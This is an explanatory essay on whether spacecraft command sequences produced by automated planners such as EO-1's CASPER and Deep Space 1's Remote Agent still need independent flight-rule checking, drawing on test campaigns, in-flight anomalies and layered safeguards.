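# Does a planner that obeys every flight rule still need an independent command checker?

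## The claim, and how spacecraft commands are planned and checked

Operators control a spacecraft by sending it command sequences, which are timed lists of commands that it often executes while out of contact with the ground. A bad sequence can do lasting harm, for instance by leaving an instrument on until it overheats or pointing a camera at the Sun. Missions therefore have flight rules, which are written constraints on operating the spacecraft, and someone checks each sequence against them before it is sent.

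On some missions, a planner produces the command sequences or most of their contents. A planner is software that chooses and schedules activities to meet goals within constraints, which can include the flight rules. If they do, and the planner works as intended, it never produces a plan that breaks a flight rule. The mission then has to decide whether it still needs an independent checker, a separate program or person that accepts or rejects commands without relying on the planner's reasoning.

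### Flight rules and the ordinary ground check

In a typical six months, the International Space Station's flight controllers handle about 1,000 generic flight rules, 100 more for particular flights, and 400 planning and crew-scheduling constraints, according to Barreiro, Chachere and colleagues in *Constraint and Flight Rule Management for Space Mission Operations*. One of their examples, rule B15-24, requires the crew to switch off the station's amateur radios during spacewalks. The rule is based on a hazard report and on an engineering analysis that found the radios could degrade the voice link to the Russian spacesuit by up to 47.2 decibels. A separate planning constraint sets aside five minutes for the crew to power the radios down. Other rules come from the manufacturer's data on hardware limits or from experience in training and flight. All of them start as prose, which flight controllers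 read and use to configure their planning and monitoring tools by hand. Barreiro and colleagues describe this process as slow and prone to error.

A rule can also be a single number. NASA's Earth Observing One (EO-1) satellite, launched in November 2000, carried Hyperion, an imager that could resolve 220 spectral bands. Because of heat, Hyperion was not allowed to stay on for more than 19 minutes. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) took this limit from the mission's operations procedures, along with a 60-minute limit for another camera on the satellite.

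Checking a sequence against the 19-minute rule takes a search and a subtraction. For each command that turns Hyperion on, at time t_on, the checker finds the next command that turns it off, at time t_off, and verifies that

t_off − t_on ≤ 19 minutes.

A command sequence that turns Hyperion on at 10:00 and off at 10:17 passes the check, but it fails if the off command is moved to 10:21. The safety analysis by Cichy and colleagues assigned this check to EO-1's operations staff.

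*Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes when flight rules are checked on missions that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) runs for NASA. The team first builds an activity plan, a timeline of observations and engineering tasks. Planning tools typically model the flight rules and help the user test the plan against them. The team then turns the plan into a sequence of commands, checks the flight rules again and validates the sequence before uplink, the transmission to the spacecraft. When data come back, operators check whether what the spacecraft did complied with the rules. How far ahead teams plan varies widely. The team of the Mars rover Curiosity plans one to three Martian days at a time, whereas the Cassini mission to Saturn had draft sequences two years before its main mission began and started revising them about 20 weeks before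 execution.

A command approval checklist can be simple. One from IBEX (2020), a NASA satellite that studies the edge of the solar system, covers a single orbit. It names two command files, lists a report of constraint violations among the supporting documents, and has columns for the date of each check and the initials of the person who did it.

So the team routinely checks for rule violations twice, first in the plan and then in the sequence made from it. This repetition seems reasonable when people do the planning, because people make mistakes.

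### What changes when a planner does the work

A planner works from a domain model, a formal description of the spacecraft, its activities and its constraints. EO-1 carried a planner named CASPER, which from 2004 took in goals such as imaging a volcano and produced a schedule of activities. Other onboard software expanded the schedule into commands. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes how CASPER started with a schedule that might contain conflicts, which are violations of mission or spacecraft constraints. It then resolved the conflicts one at a time, by moving, adding or removing an activity or by changing the level of detail at which it planned the activity, until none remained.

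The definition of an activity included the 19-minute rule. Any activity that used Hyperion broke down into a turn-on and a turn-off no more than 19 minutes apart. CASPER applied this limit while making the list of commands, whereas the ground staff checked the same limit on a finished list.

When the planner runs on the ground, little else has to change, because its plan is a file that people can read, run through other tools and correct before uplink. With an onboard planner, operators send up goals and the spacecraft generates the commands itself. Castano and colleagues stress that the ground team then cannot know in advance which activities the spacecraft will carry out, because a small change in its state or surroundings can lead to a very different but valid plan. They propose that operators simulate the possible outcomes of a set of goals before uplink and reconstruct afterwards what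 the planner did and why, but neither step lets operators read the actual commands before they run.

### The redundancy claim

The case against keeping a checker rests on three premises.

1. The domain model contains every flight rule, correctly stated.
2. The planner releases only plans that satisfy every constraint in the domain model.
3. The checker's whole job is to test whether a plan obeys the flight rules.

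The first two premises imply that every released plan obeys every flight rule. Together with the third, they imply that the checker will accept every released plan, so its verdict is known before it runs. In symbols, let M stand for all the constraints in the model together and R for all the flight rules together. Premise 1 is that M implies R. Premise 2 is that every released plan p satisfies M. It follows that p satisfies R, and since a working checker accepts exactly those plans that satisfy R, it accepts p.

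The argument holds even if the planner misses good observations or wastes fuel, as long as it never breaks a constraint. Its model can also be stricter than the rule book. A model that limited Hyperion to 17 minutes instead of 19 would work just as well, because any plan within 17 minutes is also within 19.

The claim also implies that the checker is a liability rather than a harmless extra. If the premises hold and commands that obey the rules are safe, then the checker is wrong whenever it refuses a plan. Refusing a safe command is called a false rejection, and it may cause the mission to miss an image of an eruption.

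Engineers would call the plans in premise 2 correct by construction, meaning that they come from a method meant to produce only outputs that satisfy a given specification. The specification here is the domain model, so the guarantee covers the flight rules only if premise 1 holds. The argument also requires that plans be expanded into commands accurately, since a single CASPER activity usually took tens or hundreds of commands to carry out.

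If a premise is false, the value of a checker depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the planner. Suppose an engineer enters a 19-minute limit as 90 minutes in a file that both the planner and the checker read. The planner could then schedule Hyperion for 40 minutes, and the checker would pass it. This is a common-mode error, a single mistake that defeats both safeguards. The usual remedy is diversity, which means deliberately using different teams, source documents, methods or code for each safeguard. On EO-1, a second engineer could have taken the checker's limit directly from the operations procedures.

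Reliability engineers express how often a safeguard errs as its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it gives a wrong result on an input chosen at random from its operating conditions. For a Hyperion checker, the inputs would be the sequences that EO-1's planner produced, and a checker that misjudged one in a thousand of them would have a probability of failure on demand of 0.001. A spacecraft may also have fault protection, a layer of flight software below the planner and checker that detects dangerous states and puts the spacecraft into a safe condition. EO-1's fault protection would shut down an instrument that had been on too long.

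### Why a mission would want the checker gone

The first reasons to automate planning are to save money and staff time. According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, the yearly cost of EO-1 fell from $3.6 million in fiscal 2005 to $1.6 million in fiscal 2006, and about $1 million of that drop came from new autonomy software that included CASPER. The mission's reaction time to events such as floods fell from several days to several hours. JPL also cites Data-Chaser, a space shuttle payload, where automated planning cut commanding effort by 80 percent compared with writing sequences by hand.

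These figures are good evidence for using planners, because they measure what a mission saves when people stop writing sequences. They only weakly support dropping checks, since EO-1 achieved its savings while its software deliberately kept testing constraints after planning. Removing the checker as well would save only the cost of the checking itself, which could be much less.

The harder problem is that, in practice, nobody has time to review each command from an onboard planner. EO-1 had about eight ten-minute contacts with the ground a day, or about 80 minutes in total. Some deep-space missions are in contact with their spacecraft once a week or less. Someone approving every onboard plan would need one contact to receive it and perhaps another to answer, and by then the flood that prompted the plan might have receded.

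That argument rules out human review of every command on such a mission. It is much weaker against a checking program, which can run on the spacecraft beside the planner without contact with Earth. People easily confuse the two because checks on the ground have so often been done by a person with a list.

### Who has said what

Remote Agent, the software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for parts of one week in May 1999, is a forerunner of Premise 1. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues contrast it with the usual practice, in which a large and skilled team constructs each sequence to satisfy all known operational constraints. Remote Agent's designers instead encoded the operational rules and constraints in the flight software, and operators told it which goals to reach. Nayak's team knew their colleagues would worry that the software could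 produce new, untested sequences, and responded with layered tests.

The plainest statement for premise 2 comes from *A Robust Compositional Architecture for Autonomous Systems*, by Brat, Denney and colleagues. It says that EUROPA, a planning framework descended from Remote Agent's planner, chooses actions to achieve mission goals while ensuring that flight rules are satisfied, and it calls the resulting plans safe. Two of the coauthors, Ari Jónsson and Jeremy Frank, were well placed to know because they had published on the planner's design. Yet the paper also treats validation of the domain model as a key part of making the system safe, and it has a separate program monitor each plan during execution in case the plan's assumptions stop holding.

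Control theorists go furthest towards proof. In *Application of Correct-by-Construction Principles for a Resilient Risk-Aware Architecture*, McGhan and Murray use the TuLiP toolbox, which takes a specification in linear temporal logic and synthesises a controller that provably meets it. This logic adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary true-or-false statements. If m is the number of minutes since Hyperion was last turned on, counted only while it is on, the EO-1 rule becomes "always (m ≤ 19)". The user specifies what the environment may do and what the system must do, and the proof guarantees the system's behaviour only if the environment stays within its assumed bounds. McGhan and Murray write that uncertainty in the places they want to explore "precludes any guarantees of correct behavior", even with policies that are formally correct by construction, so they want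 the spacecraft to assess risk explicitly.

None of these three groups concludes that a mission can stop checking commands. The redundancy claim is a reconstruction from what they say about models and planners and from the practical motives for cutting review. It is still worth taking seriously, because competent engineers have asserted something close to each of the first two premises, and reaching the conclusion from there takes little further argument.

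*Testing Planning Domains (without Model Checkers)*, by Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, reports that the EUROPA 2 planner produced plans for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, but that people still checked those plans by hand against the flight rules before upload. Both jobs had to be finished before the next Martian day began. Guillaume Brat also co-wrote the paper that credits EUROPA with ensuring the rules, so the two accounts do not come from opposing sides.

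Raimondi and colleagues wanted to shorten the manual step by testing the model. They took the rule that all instruments must be stowed when the rover is moving and wrote it as always (moving → stowed). They derived test cases from the formula and turned them into goals for the planner. One goal is a plan in which the rover moves with an instrument unstowed. If the planner can find such a plan, the model does not enforce the rule, and premise 1 or premise 2 is false for that rover. They present the method as a way to speed up verification and help keep plans within the rules, but they do not propose ending the hand check.

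## Tracing the planner's guarantee from written rule to executed command

When a planner is correct by construction, its plans are guaranteed to obey its domain model. Hyperion's safety also depends on steps before and after planning. Someone had to work out what would overheat the instrument, someone wrote the 19-minute rule, and someone else encoded it in the model. After the planner finishes, other software turns the plan into commands, and the hardware has to execute them. An error at any of these steps can leave Hyperion on for too long, and the planner can detect very few of these errors.

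### The 19-minute rule, link by link

The table below traces the rule through EO-1's software, where a program called SCL (Spacecraft Command Language) expanded CASPER's activities into commands and ran them. The breaks shown in the table are hypothetical.

| Link | Its part in protecting Hyperion | One way it breaks | Could the planner detect the break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' intention | Keep the instrument from overheating | The thermal analysis assumes a cooler instrument than the one in orbit, so 19 minutes is already too long | No. The planner has a time limit but no thermal analysis |
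| Written rule | Hyperion may stay on for 19 minutes at most | The rule omits cooling time, so two 18-minute sessions one minute apart both comply | No. Each session satisfies the rule |
| Model constraint | Every turn-on has a turn-off within 19 minutes | A modeller attaches the limit to imaging but forgets calibration, which also starts the instrument | No. The planner has nothing to compare the model with |
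| Planning engine | Search until the plan has no conflicts | After moving an activity, faulty code fails to recheck the time between turn-on and turn-off | Probably not, because the faulty code is the part that looks for conflicts |
| Plan | On at 10:00, off at 10:17 | The turn-on comes at the very end of one plan, and the next plan omits the turn-off | Only if the next planning run starts with a record of when Hyperion came on |
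| Expansion into commands | A script turns each activity into commands | The script adds a four-minute wait before the off command, so 17 planned minutes become 21 | Not in advance, because the plan contains activities and not the script's commands |
| Execution | The software sends each command and the instrument obeys | The software freezes after the turn-on and never sends the off command | Perhaps, if telemetry shows Hyperion still on, but only after the plan has gone wrong |

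The "correct by construction" guarantee covers only the planning engine and the plan, and it assumes that the engine's code works. The claim that an independent checker is redundant also assumes that the model contains every flight rule. The steps before the engine and after the plan need some other protection.

A flight-rule checker would also miss a bad thermal analysis or a missing cooling time, since it tests the same written rule. EO-1 had a safeguard that did not depend on the rule, so it would work even if the rule gave the wrong number of minutes. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) reports that the flight software monitored Hyperion's temperature and shut the instrument down if the temperature rose above a maximum.

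Some links failed on EO-1. Tran and colleagues sort the mission's in-flight anomalies into modelling, software, operator and hardware errors, and found that modelling errors were the most common. Testing missed many of these because EO-1 lacked a high-fidelity testbed and the team's simulators were built on wrong assumptions about the spacecraft. On 15 July 2004, for example, SCL blocked a planned downlink, and operators had to start it by hand. SCL's model required the radio transceiver's voltage and current to be at the correct level before the transceiver was switched on, but those readings are valid only once it is on. The testbed had no transceiver, and its simulator always supplied the "on" values, so the constraint had passed every test.

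The problem on 26 February 2005 was in execution. SCL commanded the cover of EO-1's other camera to close. The cover closed, but the processor was so busy that SCL missed the confirmation and sent the command again. Neither incident endangered the satellite. In *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, Chien (2022) judges that most of EO-1's anomalies were systems engineering problems that surfaced in software, rather than core coding errors such as faulty memory allocation. If so, a planner with flawless code would still have run into most of them.

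### Testing the planner on Deep Space 1

The Remote Agent team set out to test the links that the redundancy claim relies on. Remote Agent's planner produced plans for firing the probe's ion engine, photographing asteroids for navigation and communicating with Earth. A second component, the executive, carried out the plans. Both ran on board, so the team had to become confident in them before the flight.

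Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, give two conditions for correct plans. The domain model must entail the requirements on the spacecraft's behaviour, and the planner must enforce the model. These conditions are almost exactly premises 1 and 2 of the redundancy claim, that M implies R and that every released plan satisfies M. Smith et al. add that somebody must validate the requirements themselves, which are at the top of the chain.

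The researchers write that, ideally, one would prove that the model entails the requirements. They thought this might be possible for some requirements but was almost certainly undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm could settle the question for every model and requirement. So they generated many plans and checked each one.

Choosing the inputs was the hard part. The testers described the planner's input with 20 parameters, including the plan's start time, the camera's state, the engine's thrust level and the duration of the spacecraft's turns. Many of these had a huge or infinite range, so a test engineer picked a few values for each, either aiming for likely boundaries or taking a high, a middle and a low value. These values could still combine in billions of ways.

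The team cut this down with all-pairs testing, in which every pair of parameter values appears together in at least one case. Suppose that the camera switch can be off or ready, the camera can be healthy or faulty, and exposures can be short or long. There are eight combinations, but four cases cover every pair:

- off, healthy, short
- off, faulty, long
- ready, healthy, long
- ready, faulty, short

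For k parameters with v values each, the number of cases grows in proportion to (v/2) log₂ k, so doubling the number of parameters adds only a fixed number of cases. However, these cases can miss a bug that needs three particular values at once. They missed one that depended on the ion engine's start-up time, the time left until the next navigation window, and the duration of the turn to the first asteroid. The team found it by luck during integration.

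All-pairs cases are also hard to diagnose, because each one differs from a normal input in several ways. The team therefore added an all-values set, which started from a baseline input known to produce a valid plan and changed one parameter at a time. If a case failed, the changed value had caused the failure. The set needs one case for the baseline and one for every other value of each parameter, or 1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1) cases, where vᵢ is the number of values for parameter i.

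Smith and colleagues report 289 cases per test cycle, although their breakdown (126 all-pairs, 119 all-values and 22 for the planner's interfaces) adds up to 267. Each cycle took about six work-weeks. Updating and debugging the test cases and tools took three work-weeks, largely because the domain model and the planner's inputs kept changing. Reviewing the results took another one and a half, and running the cases and the analysis programs took only a tenth of a work-week.

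With so few cases, the team concentrated on variations of the two sets of goals it expected to fly, a 12-hour scenario and a six-day one. In March 1999, the Deep Space 1 project ruled out switching off the camera and cut the time allowed for thrusting, so the team had to replace the six-day scenario with a two-day one. This packed the activities more tightly, and the planner began to run out of time before finding a plan. Nayak and colleagues also attribute the late trouble to the tests' assumption that turns took at most 20 minutes, when real ones could take more than an hour.

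In response, the testers worked out 25 moments when the shape of the plan would change, and ran 88 new cases at, near and between them. They found two more bugs and estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5 percent of possible start times. These failures do not weaken the redundancy claim, since a planner that produces no plan breaks no flight rule, and the executive could hold the spacecraft in a safe idle state while it waited. But the failures show how much the test results depended on the scenario staying close to what the team had tested.

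### What the bugs mean for the claim

By the end, the team had counted 193 bugs.

| Kind of bug | Found by all-values cases | Additional bugs found by all-pairs cases | Found in other ways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan within the time limit | 20 | 12 | 1 | 33 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 | 51 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 52 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 57 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 | 193 |

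The 51 bugs that concerned plan correctness are the most direct evidence against trusting an untested planner. The all-values cases exposed 37 of them by changing one value in an input that worked, so most did not need an unusual combination of circumstances.

The 57 engine bugs matter for a different reason. Bugs in the engine can make premise 2, that the planner releases only plans that satisfy its model, false. The search algorithm stops only when no conflicts remain, but the spacecraft relies on a program to carry out that algorithm correctly. The program has to represent times correctly, find every constraint that applies to an activity, and update everything that depends on the activity when it moves. If any of that code is wrong, the planner can miss a conflict and release the plan.

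Smith and colleagues do not list what each engine bug did. Some may have crashed the planner or slowed it down without letting a bad plan through, so the 57 engine bugs are not necessarily 57 ways of breaking flight rules. Still, the engine had more bugs than any other category, and the systematic cases missed 30 of them, which turned up in the interface tests or incidentally during development. A mission that tested only its domain model, on the grounds that the engine was correct by construction, would have directed no tests at the component that contained nearly a third of the bugs.

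These bugs were in software still under development, so the 193 should not be quoted as the error rate of a flight-ready planner. Test campaigns are meant to find and fix such bugs, and nobody proposes to drop the checker before the planner is finished. These points give weaker support to the claim that the checker is redundant once the planner is finished, because the team could not tell how many bugs were left. Smith and colleagues say that they had no objective measure of the reliability they had delivered, and they thought it likely that their tests had gaps.

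The team also knowingly left some bugs in. From January 1999, a board of senior project members reviewed every proposed change to Remote Agent, because a late fix could introduce new errors and there was little time to retest. According to Nayak and colleagues, the board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Instead of fixing a bug, the team often restricted the scenario and other inputs so that it would not occur in flight. This was probably sensible, but it meant that any guarantee the software offered held only for inputs that avoided the known bugs, and the software could not enforce that condition itself.

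### A checker for every plan

Thousands of plans were too many to inspect by hand, so the team needed a program to check them. Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, describe the one they built, called the planchecker. It loaded a plan's activities into a database and expressed each constraint as a query on that database. A typical plan took about two minutes to check. The tool only had to evaluate a plan, which is much easier than searching for one.

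The planner's model had more than 200 timing constraints, counting each lowest-level clause separately, and they kept changing. Feather and Smith therefore wrote a program to translate the constraints from the planner's language into database queries, and they reran it whenever the model changed.

One of the simpler constraints concerned the ion engine, whose schedule consisted of thrust segments and idle segments. Every idle segment had to begin exactly when one thrust segment ended and end exactly when another began, with no gaps. The translator split this into two queries, so that a failure would show which end of the idle segment was at fault. The query for the later end amounts to

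∀x [Idle(x) → ∃y (Thrust(y) ∧ end(x) = start(y))].

In words, for every idle segment x in the plan, there is a thrust segment y that starts when x ends. Suppose the engine thrusts from 00:00 to 10:00, idles from 10:00 to 12:00 and thrusts again from 12:00 to 20:00. The query succeeds because a thrust segment starts at 12:00, when the only idle segment ends. If the later thrust segment starts at 12:05 instead, the query fails, and the report identifies the idle segment that no thrust segment immediately follows.

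Each of the planner's constraints required that, for every activity of one kind, there be an activity of another kind in some relation to it. The 19-minute rule has this form, since every turn-on needs a turn-off within the limit.

A constraint of this form can pass without being tested, as the idle constraint does when a plan has no idle segments. A tester who saw only "passed" might then conclude that the planner had handled the constraint correctly. The planchecker reported such cases separately. It also marked constraints that extended past the end of the plan and needed an activity in the next plan to satisfy them, and it listed what remained to be checked. For Hyperion, that list would include a turn-off left to the following plan.

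#### Why the model could not be the only standard

The automatically translated queries were a good test of the engine. If the model limits an activity to 19 minutes and the planner schedules it for 25, the query finds the violation because it checks the finished plan with separate code. The query cannot find an error in the model, however, because the translator copies any wrong limit into it.

Smith and colleagues had this problem in mind when they wrote that there is "little point in validating the model against itself". Out of context, the remark could seem to dismiss their own translated checks, but it concerns a different link. To ask whether a plan satisfies M is a sensible way of testing whether the engine enforces M. It gives no evidence that M implies R, since R appears nowhere in the test. (EO-1's team later generated some of its onboard checks from CASPER's model, with the same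 limitation.)

To check the model against the requirements, the Remote Agent team needed a second specification, so it wrote a small set of requirements in first-order predicate logic, the language of "for every" and "there exists" used in the query above. Spacecraft engineers reviewed English versions of these requirements, and the planchecker tested every plan against the logical versions. If a plan satisfied the model but failed this test, the most likely cause was an error in the model.

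Smith extended the planchecker to check the link from written rule to planner model. The planner's language allowed only certain kinds of constraint, so modellers sometimes had to split a simple rule into several constraints that were meant to add up to the original. The database language was more flexible and could often express the original rule as a single query. Smith could run that query on the plans to test whether the constraints together enforced the rule. Feather and Smith say this extra validation took very little time.

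Their summary of the project describes checking thousands of test cases against "hundreds of flight rules". Most of those rules seem to have been the translated planner constraints, and calling them flight rules assumes premise 1. The independently reviewed set was much smaller and not fully independent, since the planning team drafted the requirements and the spacecraft engineers only validated them. A rule unknown to the planning team could be missing from both the model and the requirements unless a reviewer noticed. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements might be incomplete, or that their English versions might not match the logic. Chien says that formal specifications in general are themselves suspect, so the specification used to verify a planner may need its own verification process.

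#### Right for the right reasons

Each plan contained a schedule and a rationale, which recorded the constraints the planner had taken into account for each activity. The planner experts asked for the rationale to be checked too, although a checker does not strictly need it to determine whether a plan satisfies the constraints.

The planchecker worked out for itself which constraints applied to a plan and checked that the rationale listed exactly those constraints. For example, a plan might correctly place an idle segment between two thrust segments while its rationale never mentions the idle constraint. The planner may then have got the schedule right by accident, and might get it wrong with slightly different goals.

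The comparison also exposed errors in the planchecker. If the rationale included a constraint that the planchecker had overlooked, the tool might have been passing plans without testing them properly. Feather and Smith found such wrongful passes harder to recognise than false alarms, which attract attention. Feather, who wrote the tool and was not a planning expert, also planted errors in good plans to see whether it caught them.

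The tool often raised false alarms during development. When it reported many anomalies at once, Feather learned to suspect a misunderstanding of the planner's language, because real errors in plans were rare by comparison. This puts the bug table in context, since a planner can have dozens of correctness bugs over its development and still produce mostly good plans. A new checker may at first be wrong more often than the planner it checks.

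### A correct plan and a frozen executive

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. The planner caused some alarm almost at once, because telemetry showed it searching along a different path than it had in ground tests. The path changed because the spacecraft's file of asteroid goals differed from the testbed's, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It solved that problem correctly, and Smith and colleagues report no planner faults during the experiment.

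The planner's testers deserve credit for this success, but it is limited evidence about rare errors. Chien puts Remote Agent's total time in control at about 48 hours, over two periods, which was only enough time for a handful of plans. The team had also designed the goals to avoid situations known to cause the planner trouble.

At about 7:00 the next morning, the operators realised that Remote Agent had not sent the expected command for the ion engine to stop thrusting. The plan contained the right activity, but the executive had stopped working through it. The spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger, so the team sent the executive low-level commands to gather information, then ended the run with about 70 percent of the experiment's objectives achieved.

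The cause was a deadlock between two threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side while the processor switches between them. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain the error through another piece of the executive's code that had the same flaw. In outline, it works like this:

1. Thread A checks whether any new event has occurred. None has, so it decides to go to sleep until one does.
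2. Before A actually falls asleep, the processor switches to thread B, which signals an event.
3. The processor switches back to A. It has already made its check, so it goes to sleep and misses the signal.
4. B now waits for something that only A can provide, while A waits for a signal from B. Neither can continue.

The executive's programmers had left out a critical section, a stretch of code during which the processor may not switch to another thread. If the check and the decision to sleep are both inside a critical section, B cannot signal between the two.

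Ordinary testing had little chance of catching this, because the switch has to happen in a tiny interval. Nayak and colleagues say that the two threads had raced each other thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock, and Havelund and colleagues say that the error did not appear in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. Pecheur notes in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that when software of this kind passes a test, it is not guaranteed to pass the same test next time, because the threads may run in a different order.

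Model checking had already found the same kind of mistake in another part of the executive. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues analysed that part with SPIN, a model checker that explores every possible ordering of events in a simplified version of a program. They found five errors, one of which had exactly the pattern that later caused the deadlock, and suggested a critical section as the solution. Their analysis had not covered the code that failed in flight. After the deadlock, a group that had no contact with the people debugging the flight software picked out the suspicious code by eye, modelled it and found the error within a short time.

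The Remote Agent team quickly wrote a patch, but the Deep Space 1 project declined to send it because nobody had tested it enough and the deadlock seemed unlikely to recur. On Friday, the original software ran a new six-hour scenario. Supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence. The rest of the run completed the experiment's objectives.

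Nayak and colleagues report that, besides checking plans, the team ran automated checks for flight-rule violations and had the spacecraft's subsystem engineers review records of what the executive did in the normal scenarios. These steps could catch a bad expansion of a plan into commands, but not a deadlock that never happened on the ground.

On EO-1, a similar deadlock could have occurred just after SCL turned Hyperion on at 10:00. The plan would still have shown a turn-off at 10:17, and any checker that read the plan or the finished command sequence would have correctly accepted it. According to Cichy and colleagues, EO-1 also had rules in SCL that timed how long the instrument had been on and would switch it off if necessary. If the deadlock had frozen all of SCL, those rules would have stopped too, and Hyperion would have depended on EO-1's fault protection alone.

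## Deciding where the checker gets its rules

If a mission keeps a checker, the checker's rules can come from three places. Software can translate them from the planner's domain model. The team that built the model can code the written flight rules a second time. Or people who have not seen the model can work out how commands could damage the spacecraft and write checks against that. This choice probably matters more than the checker's programming language or the computer it runs on, because a rule that is wrong at its source stays wrong in every program that copies it.

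### What each source can reveal

Let M again stand for the constraints in the planner's model and R for the flight rules, and let C stand for the checker's rules. If the planner's code works, every plan satisfies M, so a plan that violates R reaches the spacecraft only if it also satisfies C. When the checker's rules come from the planner's model, C is the same as M, and every plan passes the checker, including those that violate R.

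For instance, if the model lists Hyperion's 19-minute limit as 90 minutes, a check translated from the model passes a 40-minute session. A checker whose author separately misread the limit as 25 minutes is also wrong, but it still rejects that session. A checker with errors can therefore still be useful, as long as its errors differ from the model's.

The table below compares the three sources on some hypothetical errors. We assume that every checker reads the finished commands, so the checkers differ only in where their rules come from.

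| Error | Rules translated from the model | Flight rules coded again by the same team | Separate hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty planner code schedules a session over the limit | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A script adds a four-minute wait before the off command | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A modeller types 90 instead of 19 | Missed | Caught, if the team goes back to the document | Caught |
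| The modellers think the limit covers imaging time, when it covers all the time the instrument is on | Missed | Probably missed | Probably caught |
| The written rule omits cooling time between sessions | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the analysts ask what else could overheat Hyperion |
| The thermal analysis is wrong, and 19 minutes is too long | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the analysts redo the calculation |

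A second reading by the same team protects well against slips but much less well against misunderstandings, which the team will usually repeat in the second version. The planchecker that Feather and Smith built for Deep Space 1 combined these first two sources.

A hazard analysis can reveal hazards that the flight rules don't cover, because it starts from the damage that could occur. It can also miss hazards that the rules do cover, because some rules come from years of experience that an outsider lacks. A mission that can afford a hazard analysis should therefore use it to supplement the flight rules, not replace them.

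### EO-1's four levels of protection

EO-1's engineers used all three sources and published enough detail to show what each contributed. CASPER, the planner, worked over tens of minutes and predicted how the spacecraft's state and resources would change. SCL, the executive, worked over seconds. It had a more detailed model of the spacecraft's current state but generally did not predict future states. Below both was the spacecraft's original flight software, which received commands from SCL in the same form as commands from the ground and treated them the same way. Its fault protection could reject a dangerous command from either one.

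Chien and colleagues add that CASPER and SCL ran on the data recorder's processor, separate from the computer that ran the spacecraft's control software. Both programs sent all their commands through one interface, which operators could switch off.

Before the flight, specialists in areas such as power, pointing and Hyperion studied a description of the new software and the commands it could issue. They then listed ways the software could harm the spacecraft. Chien reports that they considered more than 80. For each hazard, the team looked for safeguards in ground procedures, CASPER, SCL and the flight software. According to Tran and colleagues, the team implemented every safeguard it could with reasonable effort.

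Cichy and colleagues published the results for two hazards:

| Level | An instrument overheats because it stays on too long | An instrument is exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operations staff | Find the turn-off after each turn-on and check the time between them | Check the spacecraft's orientation whenever the covers are open |
| CASPER | Plan each turn-on and turn-off within the limit | Plan turns of the spacecraft only while the covers are closed |
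| SCL | Time how long the instrument has been on and switch it off if necessary | Block a turn if the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shut down an instrument that has been on too long | Put the spacecraft into a safe state if the covers are open and it points near the Sun |

All four safeguards against overheating depend on a time limit. They check for violations in different places, which helps if a script adds a delay or a command goes missing, but all four could fail if the limit is too long. EO-1's temperature monitor would then be the remaining protection.

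The safeguards against sunlight are more varied. CASPER and SCL restrict when the spacecraft may turn, while the operations staff and the flight software check where it points. Suppose EO-1 closes its covers, turns until the instruments face the Sun, and then opens the covers. The CASPER and SCL rules in the table would allow this because the covers were closed during the turn. CASPER's rule assumes that the instruments point at Earth whenever the spacecraft is not turning. The operations staff and the flight software do not rely on that assumption, so they could catch the mistake.

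Another advantage of the fault protection was its age. EO-1 had been flying with it for more than two years before the autonomy software went on board, so nobody could have copied its limits from CASPER's model. The modellers did draw on the fault protection documents, however, reasoning that acceptable operations should never trigger a fault monitor. This was sensible, but if a monitor's threshold was too generous, they could have carried that error into CASPER even without any shared code.

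### Checks generated from the planner's model

The team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model by translating certain kinds of constraint into scripts. For each activity, the script checked that the spacecraft had enough of any resource the activity used and was in any state the activity required. The script also ran activities in order when the model required it.

EO-1's data recorder, for example, could hold at most 63 files. Before a recording, the script added the number of files already on the recorder to the number the recording would create, and went ahead only if the total was 63 or less. Suppose CASPER planned to add five files based on a count of 50, but the recorder actually held 60. The total would be 65, and SCL would not start the recording.

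SCL's generated checks were more useful than the translated part of the planchecker. The planchecker compared a finished plan with the model's constraints, whereas SCL compared the real spacecraft's state with those constraints just before the command, so it could catch a plan that had gone out of date. Chien suggests that the generated checks could count as a form of runtime validation, which seems fair for this kind of error. But if the recorder had actually failed at 60 files, both programs would still have used 63 as the limit.

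JPL reports that SCL also could not check every state and resource for each command, because it received spacecraft data at varying rates. For time-critical commands, the team left out several checks. SCL then issued those commands much as the original flight software would have run a stored sequence.

#### The Hyperion calibration listing

Cichy and colleagues print the model and the generated script for one Hyperion calibration. The model requires the recorder to be in record mode and ycovrstat, the variable for the status of Hyperion's cover, to be "closed". The script allows five seconds to confirm both conditions, starts the instrument, waits for the length of the calibration and stops it.

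However, the comments beside the code and the main text of the paper both require the cover to be open. The reprint in the proceedings of the *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* (2005) has the same mismatch.

This could be a misprint or come from the way the team named the cover's positions, and it is not evidence of an error in flight. The *EO-1/Hyperion Science Data User's Guide* suggests that the code is right and the comments are wrong. It gives the variable's values as 0 for closed, 1 for a solar calibration position and 2 for open. In the standard imaging sequence, Hyperion takes a dark reading before the cover opens, then two more and a reading of its calibration lamp after the cover closes. If the listing is for one of these calibrations, "closed" is correct.

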